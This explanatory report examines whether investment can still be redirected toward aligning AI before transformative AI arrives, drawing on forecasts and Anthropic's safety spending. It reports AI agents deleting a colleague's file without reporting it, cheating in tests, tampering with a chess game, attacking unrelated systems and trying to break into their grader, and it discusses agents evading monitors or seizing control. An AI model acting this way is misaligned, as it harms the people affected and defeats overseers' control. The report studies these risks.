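# Whether There Is Time to Redirect Investment Toward Value-Aligned AI

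## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies and investors are putting very large sums into making artificial intelligence (AI) more capable, and much less into making AI systems do what people want. Some researchers and company leaders argue that this balance has to change soon, because AI powerful enough to remake the economy may arrive before work on its behaviour has had time to succeed. They also argue that money redirected in a few years may improve safety far less than the same money redirected today.

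### Basic terms

The deadline in the argument is the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is that AI systems can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. The second is that they can perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The third is that a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, is itself the main driver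 of the transition.

A system can therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stricter standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses the term for AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans. Forecasters use different definitions, so a forecast date means little without the definition behind it. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across the original definition of transformative AI misunderstand it.

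*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines a system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them. Alignment is the system's propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. Value-aligned AI, then, is AI whose goals and conduct match what its developers, users and society intend, even when nobody is checking.

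For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from Gray Swan, an AI safety firm that tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent's job was to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had the skill to free the space, but nobody who asks for more room on a shared disk wants a colleague's work destroyed. A more skilful agent with the same tendencies would only have deleted the file faster.

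Alignment research is work on making AI systems value-aligned and on finding out whether they are. Companies and funders usually report the wider category of safety research, which also includes monitoring, evaluation, security and protection against misuse. The agenda that Casper and Mindermann coordinated even includes screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. A figure for safety spending will therefore overstate spending on alignment, sometimes by a lot.

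Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, and it overlaps with safety research. Casper and Mindermann note that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, so improving either is also a commercial advance.

### What there is to invest

Investment here means money, computing power and skilled people. Computing power, or compute, consists of the chips, software and data centres that developers need to train, study and run AI systems.

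Different parties control compute, access to unreleased models, money and talent. The large AI companies decide how to use most of the compute at the frontier, and they alone decide who may study a model before its release. Money is spread more widely, among company boards, governments, foundations and private investors. Skilled people choose their own employers, but somebody has to train them first, and they can only take jobs that somebody has funded.

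These resources do not convert into one another quickly, and pledged money starts to matter for alignment only once someone has turned it into working hours and computing time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher describes as rough, considers a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. AI safety funders would then be fairly rich because of their stakes in AI companies, but would probably be unable to spend most of the money effectively in time. Talent would be scarce, and few projects can usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars when there is little time to start organisations or train researchers.

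### Where the idea came from

In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed what he called differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since a ban would fail somewhere, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in which order. He therefore argued that policy should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that protect against the dangers of others. His examples were developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom meant this as an alternative to slowing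 technology as a whole.

In the same paper, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He acknowledged its dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them eventually and that a superintelligence could help with other risks in the meantime. The principle therefore does not settle which technologies count as protective. Bostrom later applied it to the governance of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the encyclopedia article *Differential technological development*. For AI, the protective technology is alignment, so the principle becomes a recommendation to invest in speeding up alignment relative to capability.

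In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had expected to find a well-staffed field, wrote that almost nobody was working on the central problem of alignment. He estimated that there were roughly 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning worldwide. At OpenAI, a company of about 400, he counted around seven people on the team working on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. These figures are now dated, and they were rough even then, since the 100,000 included many people who had nothing to do with frontier systems. Aschenbrenner also argued that the usual way of aligning models, which relied on humans judging their outputs, would fail once humans could no longer tell good outputs from bad. That diagnosis has held up better than his figures. He still thought the problem solvable, and wanted billion-dollar projects modelled on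 Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines.

### The five premises

The present argument joins Bostrom's concern with sequence to Aschenbrenner's concern with effort. It has five premises:

1. Transformative AI may come soon.
2. Too little investment now goes to aligning it.
3. Redirected investment takes time to work.
4. After a certain point redirection no longer helps, or helps far less.
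5. Acting now is worth its cost.

If transformative AI may come soon, and redirecting investment achieves little after a certain point, then the time left for useful action may be short. Because results lag behind the decision to fund them, a society that waits for certainty may decide too late. So far, this establishes only a risk of acting too late. The shortfall in premise 2 is what needs correcting, and premise 5 is the reason to correct it now. The conclusion is that investment should move toward alignment without delay.

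Someone who thinks transformative AI will most likely take decades can still accept premise 1, because it contains the word "may". In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%, and that was an important part of his case for making AI risk a priority. To reject the premise, a sceptic has to think early arrival so improbable that it is not worth preparing for. That position has become harder to defend now that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have reported fast gains in the skills that would speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues still consider a plateau before 2030 plausible, as well as a dramatic acceleration.

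Sceptics of premise 2 believe that developers are already solving the problem in the ordinary course of building products, and they have some good evidence. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that in 2025 the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against a program it could not beat, and o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but the best models do look better behaved than their predecessors.

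How reassuring that is depends on whether good conduct in tests carries over to work that nobody can check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks the hard part is still to come. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, by mhdempsey, summarises his view that current models are aligned because people can still verify their outputs and inspect their reasoning. Even in tests, every model that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had checked for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026).

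Casper and Mindermann want more investment, but one of their claims supports a subtler objection to premise 2. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, part of the shortfall comes from developers' weak incentives to use what researchers have already found, and more research money would not fix that part.

People object to Premise 3 for two different reasons. Some expect AI systems to do alignment research themselves. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a given job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without searching for candidates. Funding would then produce research almost immediately, and starting late would do little harm. Others doubt that the research can succeed at any speed. One reader replied to Aschenbrenner that people, companies and nations have conflicting values, that alignment with all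 of them may be impossible, and that belief in a coming solution encourages the industry to charge ahead. Aschenbrenner's answer to pessimists was that so little effort had gone into alignment that the lack of progress was almost no evidence either way. That is fair, but it gives no positive reason to expect success.

A sceptic can object to premise 4 that engineers usually fix technologies after seeing them fail, and that AI will leave room for this too. The reply is that this depends on how fast AI progresses. In Forethought's assessment, the most practical defences use weaker, trusted models to watch and train stronger ones, and these defences work less well if capabilities jump. If progress is slow, institutions get warnings and have time to act on them. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development than for someone who expects decades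 of gradual improvement.

People who accept the other premises may still reject Premise 5. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Attention is also scarce. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but want public debate to centre on holding people answerable for AI rather than on AGI. By contrast, Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, recommends that governments fund alignment while regulation is stalled.

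### Window and lead time

Premises 1, 3 and 4 come together in a comparison of two lengths of time. The window is the time left in which redirected investment can still affect how the first transformative systems behave. The lead time runs from the decision to redirect until developers use the results in the systems that matter. Call the window W and the lead time L, both in years. Nobody knows either, so the risk of being too late is a probability:

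P(W < L)

If the decision itself slips by d years, the risk becomes P(W < L + d).

Suppose the window is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 10 years, and the lead time is 2 years. The chance of being late is one in four, even though the median window of 4 years is twice the lead time. A delay of 2 years raises that chance to one in two. Comparing only a best guess for the window with a best guess for the lead time misses this risk, and the uncertainty about the window is large. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave anyone with a wide range of possible dates.

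The two quantities are also linked. Rapid AI progress shortens the window, but it may also shorten the lead time if AI takes over some of the research. An estimate that treats them as independent could be too high or too low.

The benefit of the investment probably declines gradually as the time to spare, W − L, shrinks. The formula so far simplifies this by assuming that the investment does full good when W − L is positive and none when it is negative. Results that miss the first transformative systems may still improve their successors, and half of a research programme may arrive in time even if the whole does not. "Too late" then means that much of the value is lost, but a late or partial redirection can still be worth making.

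Lead times also differ between kinds of work. Forethought expects that if AI automates its own research by 2027, detailed plans built on techniques that are ready today will be especially valuable, and outreach to school and university students will be worth much less than if automation came in 2035 or 2045. In its view, efforts to reduce the risk that AI systems seize control have the most leverage in scenarios 2 to 10 years away. People who can start work immediately matter most at the near end of that range, and funders at the far end. An experienced alignment researcher and a foundation with a billion dollars may therefore face different odds of being too late, even if they agree on every forecast.

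## When it would be too late to redirect investment

Whether investment is redirected too late depends on which events have already happened. People could irreversibly lose control of AI systems. AI companies could automate AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than safety work. Or the designs, rules and market positions around AI could become much harder to change than they are now. The amount of useful work left to fund would differ greatly from one event to another.

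### Three events that could close the window

It would be too late to redirect investment after an irreversible loss of control, because the people who wanted to redirect the money and computers would no longer control them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American think tank Institute for Progress, describes how this might happen. AI companies already struggle to monitor and control new models, and much faster progress could leave their safeguards further behind the models' ability to evade them. Competition would discourage any one company from stopping to catch up. More speculatively, a company might put a model with harmful tendencies in charge of building its successors, and that model could weaken the safeguards meant for them. A temporary loss of control would still leave time to redirect investment.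 For example, a company that catches its agents misbehaving and shuts them down can spend the following months on prevention.

Fist and colleagues define full automation of AI research as AI systems running the entire research and development process. They are concerned about how large and how frequent the resulting jumps in capability would be. Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a marked rise in the hacking skills of frontier models, and in the most worrying scenarios, jumps at least that large happen every week or every day. If a safety team needed a month to examine a model, the model would then be obsolete before the team finished.

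Redirection would still be possible at that point, and might even be more productive than before, because the company could assign its large automated workforce to alignment. Fist and colleagues build on this possibility by proposing thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, with incentives for any company that crosses one to move compute and talent into spreading existing capabilities or making further automation safer. Everyone outside the companies would lose most of their influence, though. If the best models stay in-house, a foundation or university would have little to offer, and a few executives would decide whether to redirect investment. Redirecting it would also achieve much less if nobody could trust the AI systems doing the alignment research.

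How long the chance to redirect investment would last depends on the takeoff period, the months or years between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models add research labour, and the larger research effort produces still more capable models. If each turn of the loop brings a faster gain than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating. If the gains shrink, the boost from automation fades and people have longer to respond.

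Hardening is more gradual. Developers build on existing designs, legislators write rules around existing products, and companies sign long-term infrastructure contracts. Fist and colleagues fear that a backlash against AI could also produce poorly reasoned rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. Money redirected after such choices can still do good, but redirecting it late is usually more expensive because some of the money has to go towards undoing them. Positions in AI also don't stay fixed for long. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for Forethought in 2026, pointed out that there had been no large language models nine years earlier, and that by 2035 a burst bubble might have removed today's leading companies.

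### Forecasts of arrival in 2027 or 2028

The most detailed of the recent early forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 10 November 2026. It uses two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before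 2029.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on 11 weeks of work by a small team, who examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and the study tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November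 2026 at less than 4%.

They then extrapolated in several ways. Projecting recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, along a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks point to late 2027. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 moved the median later.

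This agreement is weak evidence because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from a single company, so an error in either could shift several results together. METR's estimate is also imprecise. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its view.

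Data from OpenAI seem to show a more dramatic change. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

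That does not mean that models became useful seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI had made nearly all of that progress in the second stage of training, in which models learn to reason and to act as assistants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise notes that the measure does not depend on that second stage at all. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR acknowledged in December that two broader capability indices had not broken their trends when the loss figures did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer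 outputs.

Like the AI Futures Project, other forecasters brought their dates forward. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Company leaders had already named similar years. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. In October, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These leaders know things that outsiders do not, but they also benefit when investors believe such AI is close.

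### Whether AI is causing the acceleration

If AI is speeding up its own development, the acceleration should compound, but it may soon fade if the companies are only benefiting from earlier work.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, takes the second view of OpenAI's loss data. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of ordinary human research, released over a few months, would produce the same kink in the graph. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the kink may be a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

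nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, offers a similar account of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on its own capability index to April 2024, around the rise of models trained to reason. nostalgebraist argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's trend approximately doubled in slope only in late 2025. On this reading both companies got one speed-up from the same technique, at different times. Nobody credited the earlier one to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much.

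METR's account is compatible with this, since METR says factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. The dispute is therefore about what has sustained the pace since then, and most of the evidence that might settle it is confidential. Independent measurement had not settled it by August, when Epoch's index still showed no recent speed-up, according to Fist and colleagues.

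If the backlog explanation is right, the window is longer, but by less than one might expect, because even a one-off jump leaves models closer to automating research. The AI Futures Project's straight-line projection still puts a superhuman researcher in 2027 if the recent pace continues, even with no further acceleration. Davidson has moved strongly toward expecting full automation earlier, but only moderately toward expecting runaway progress afterward. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the most sceptical theories of bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

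### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting geopolitics, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

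Todd includes his own wrong predictions. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

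Optimists do much worse in a tally of well-known public predictions. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so its sample leans toward rash ones, but the pattern is still informative. The success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about changes at work: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI writing 90% of code, and agents joining the workforce in 2025. Todd likewise notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. Recent forecasts have been too cautious about what models can do, while the famous bold ones have been too confident about how quickly workplaces would change.

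The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff during 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, the group believed that the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

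Kokotajlo's own dates have also moved in both directions. His median for AI that could replace 99% of remote workers was once 2027, and he later pushed his dates back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his median for AI that makes human programmers dispensable, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects a slower transition, has also moved his dates earlier since 2023. But in August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, without the very large jumps he had thought possible.

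### Preparing for early arrival without betting everything on it

Forecasters who change their predictions by years within months should not be confident of any single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for a wide range of dates because well-informed people disagree and because many of their own ranges are wide. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to sometime after 2050.

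| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best humans without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 (Croxton) | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
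| METR's simple model, February 2026 (Fist and colleagues) | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development tasks | By 2032 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster (Forethought) | Learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 (Forethought) | Could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
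| Ege Erdil (Forethought) | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. AI could replace a company's researchers well before it doubles the world's rate of technological progress, so two people with the same expectations could give dates years apart. Ord also wrote before METR's study appeared, so his median doesn't account for it and may need revising. His argument for a wide range holds up better, because the disputes about the study are a reason for doubt.

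Waiting for the uncertainty about timing to clear is a poor plan. Ord expects it to last until the events begin, when only hurried responses will be possible. He recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

A small calculation shows how hedging differs from betting. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good whenever transformative AI arrives, and a slow project does 3 units, but only if it is finished before AI arrives. If the probability of early arrival is p, the slow project is worth 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than the quick one when p is below two-thirds. Now suppose the world would be unprepared for early arrival, so the quick project does 3 units of good in that case and 1 unit otherwise. It is then worth 1 + 2p on average, which is better than the slow project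 when p is above two-fifths.

Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of coming within five years. At that probability, the slow project is the better choice under both assumptions. Ord reasons similarly about whether to write a book that needs five years to have an effect. At 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for 2027 alone, the better choice depends on how unprepared the world would be. Funders can and should support both kinds of work, because the first few million spent on emergency preparations probably achieve more than the last few. Only someone almost certain that transformative AI will arrive early has reason to give up slow projects altogether.

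Ord thinks that governments and the wider public hedge far too little against early arrival, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and bet on it. They risk their credibility as well as money. If people associate them with a particular year and it passes uneventfully, the public may dismiss their later warnings just when long timelines have made those warnings relevant.

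### Slow institutions

The capability forecasts that came true early and the workplace forecasts that came true late fit the position of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform institutions such as clinical trials so that the benefits arrive sooner. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

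If they are right, rules and markets will take longer to harden than company leaders suggest, and society will have years to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues would use some of that time to build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Alignment is only one part of the portfolio they favour.

Slow adoption by institutions offers less protection against loss of control. Agents that escape a developer's supervision do so on existing computers and networks, whether or not hospitals or law firms have adopted AI. The time left to redirect investment could therefore be short even if AI spreads slowly through the economy.

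Kapoor and colleagues challenge the early forecasts most directly on research automation. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they think most evaluations of self-improving AI measure only the checkable kind. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Fist and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Anthropic, whose models worked for several days on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers. Both findings may be right, because progress on Anthropic's problem had a numerical score, while writing a good paper also requires deciding what is worth asking. If AI research needs that judgment at every step, full automation could come considerably later than 2027. AI that does only the scorable part could still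 greatly accelerate a company's research.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. The episode is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that the agents tried to break into the system that graded their work. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei runs a rival of OpenAI, but he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

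When agents first slipped out of control, people regained control and research continued with better information about what can go wrong. That counts against the idea that a single failure ends the chance to act. But Amodei attributes the small damage to the agents' limited abilities and thinks that an equally misaligned but more capable group could have caused a catastrophe. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The point of no return, if there is one, depends on how capable agents are and how strong defences are, and both were changing while companies responded.

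Research automation may not produce a visible incident. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for it, a capability level meant to trigger extra caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and an evaluator with extensive access cannot agree on whether models have crossed a threshold, a plan to redirect investment once they do may start late.

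The incident also suggests that redirecting investment can become more useful for a time before it becomes less useful. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive or act coherently enough to be worth studying for these dangers. He writes that current models offer almost endless insight into how alignment succeeds and fails. Some of the most important research may therefore have been impossible until shortly before the deadline.

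Companies did make changes after the incident. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the American government to support the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. In September, Amodei named the incident as one of two reasons for his proposal to slow down, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. In October, after its models took further unintended actions, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet, as AI Forecast Ledger recorded. In November, OpenAI published its loss data to help establish shared safety measures, although competitors could learn from the data. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman said the companies had also agreed, under an accord with the White House, to develop common safety standards.

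Within four months, a nearly harmless warning had changed who watches the models, where agents may run and what companies disclose. Executives could order most of these steps quickly and at little cost compared with what they spend on capabilities. None of the steps set a larger safety share, the fraction of a stated budget of money, compute or staff that goes to safety research. Amodei promised to redouble Anthropic's work on safety and alignment but attached no figure to that promise. The parts of his plan that would bind competitors need government action, and he expected the danger to become severe within a year.

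## How much goes to alignment now, and whether competition would raise it

Amodei attached no figure to his promise to redouble Anthropic's safety work, but there is a baseline. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. That figure is unusually specific for a leading AI company, but it covers only research compute, which is part of what Anthropic spends, and it includes safety work other than alignment.

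### What the 6% covers

The estimate is a share of computing, so it leaves out salaries. It also excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic itself decided which work to count as safety, and another company might classify it differently.

One week is also a short sample. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research compute, and a training run using 40 units ends and isn't replaced, the safety share rises to 10% even though the safety teams' work hasn't changed. The week in July was also about two months before Amodei's promise, so the share may have changed since.

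The figure also can't be applied to the whole industry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed so that it could sell shares to the public, describes the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company with that purpose probably gives safety a larger share than most of its rivals do.

### From a percentage to a sum of money

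Converting the 6% to dollars requires an estimate of Anthropic's spending on research compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would spend almost $40 billion in a year. That total presumably covers both research and serving customers, and the split is uncertain.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, which puts research at about 60% of the combined amount. It described these estimates as somewhat speculative because they came from press reports of Anthropic's projections.

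The 2025 split may no longer hold, because revenue has grown so quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of about $4.5 billion in all of 2025 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In 2025, serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the entire compute bill, so serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue. If it cost 40 cents per dollar, about a third of the compute bill was left for research, rising to about two-thirds at 20 cents. A research share of 30 to 70% therefore seems reasonable.

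| Assumed research share of compute | Research compute per year | Safety work, at 6% of research compute | Safety work as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $12 billion | $0.7 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | $20 billion | $1.2 billion | 3.0% |
| 60%, as in 2025 | $24 billion | $1.4 billion | 3.6% |
| 70% | $28 billion | $1.7 billion | 4.2% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic is using computing power worth roughly $0.7 to $1.7 billion a year for safety, if the July week was typical and the company keeps spending at its third-quarter rate for a full year. Spending was much lower earlier in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first six months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, spending for the calendar year will be about $29 billion, and the range for safety falls to $0.5 to $1.2 billion.

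The estimate for safety also depends on the price of compute. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter compute came from short-term deals, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If they cost 50% more, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.3 billion at long-term prices, and the estimate for safety would shrink by a sixth. If safety teams mostly use the cheaper machines, the true figure is even lower.

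Executives could not redirect the whole $40 billion to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control that capacity well enough to reassign it. Anthropic still pays for it. Where Anthropic does control the machines, it can probably divide their use more flexibly, since it both trains and serves its models on Amazon's and Google's chips (Willison, 2026).

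### Choosing a denominator

The middle estimate of $1.2 billion is 6% of Anthropic's research compute, 3% of all its compute, and 1.7% of its operating costs at a yearly rate. Revenue and the operating loss imply that those costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, or $70 billion a year.

The share looks even smaller when measured against a broader total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's safety compute comes to about 0.4% of that, but the comparison is nearly meaningless because it sets one company's spending against a whole country's investment in a different year. The share should be measured against a budget that somebody could redirect to safety, and for compute the research budget comes closest.

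Public spending on alignment is harder to assess. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants related to AI from 2013 to 2024, but that total covers AI of every kind. Alignment probably received only a small part of that.

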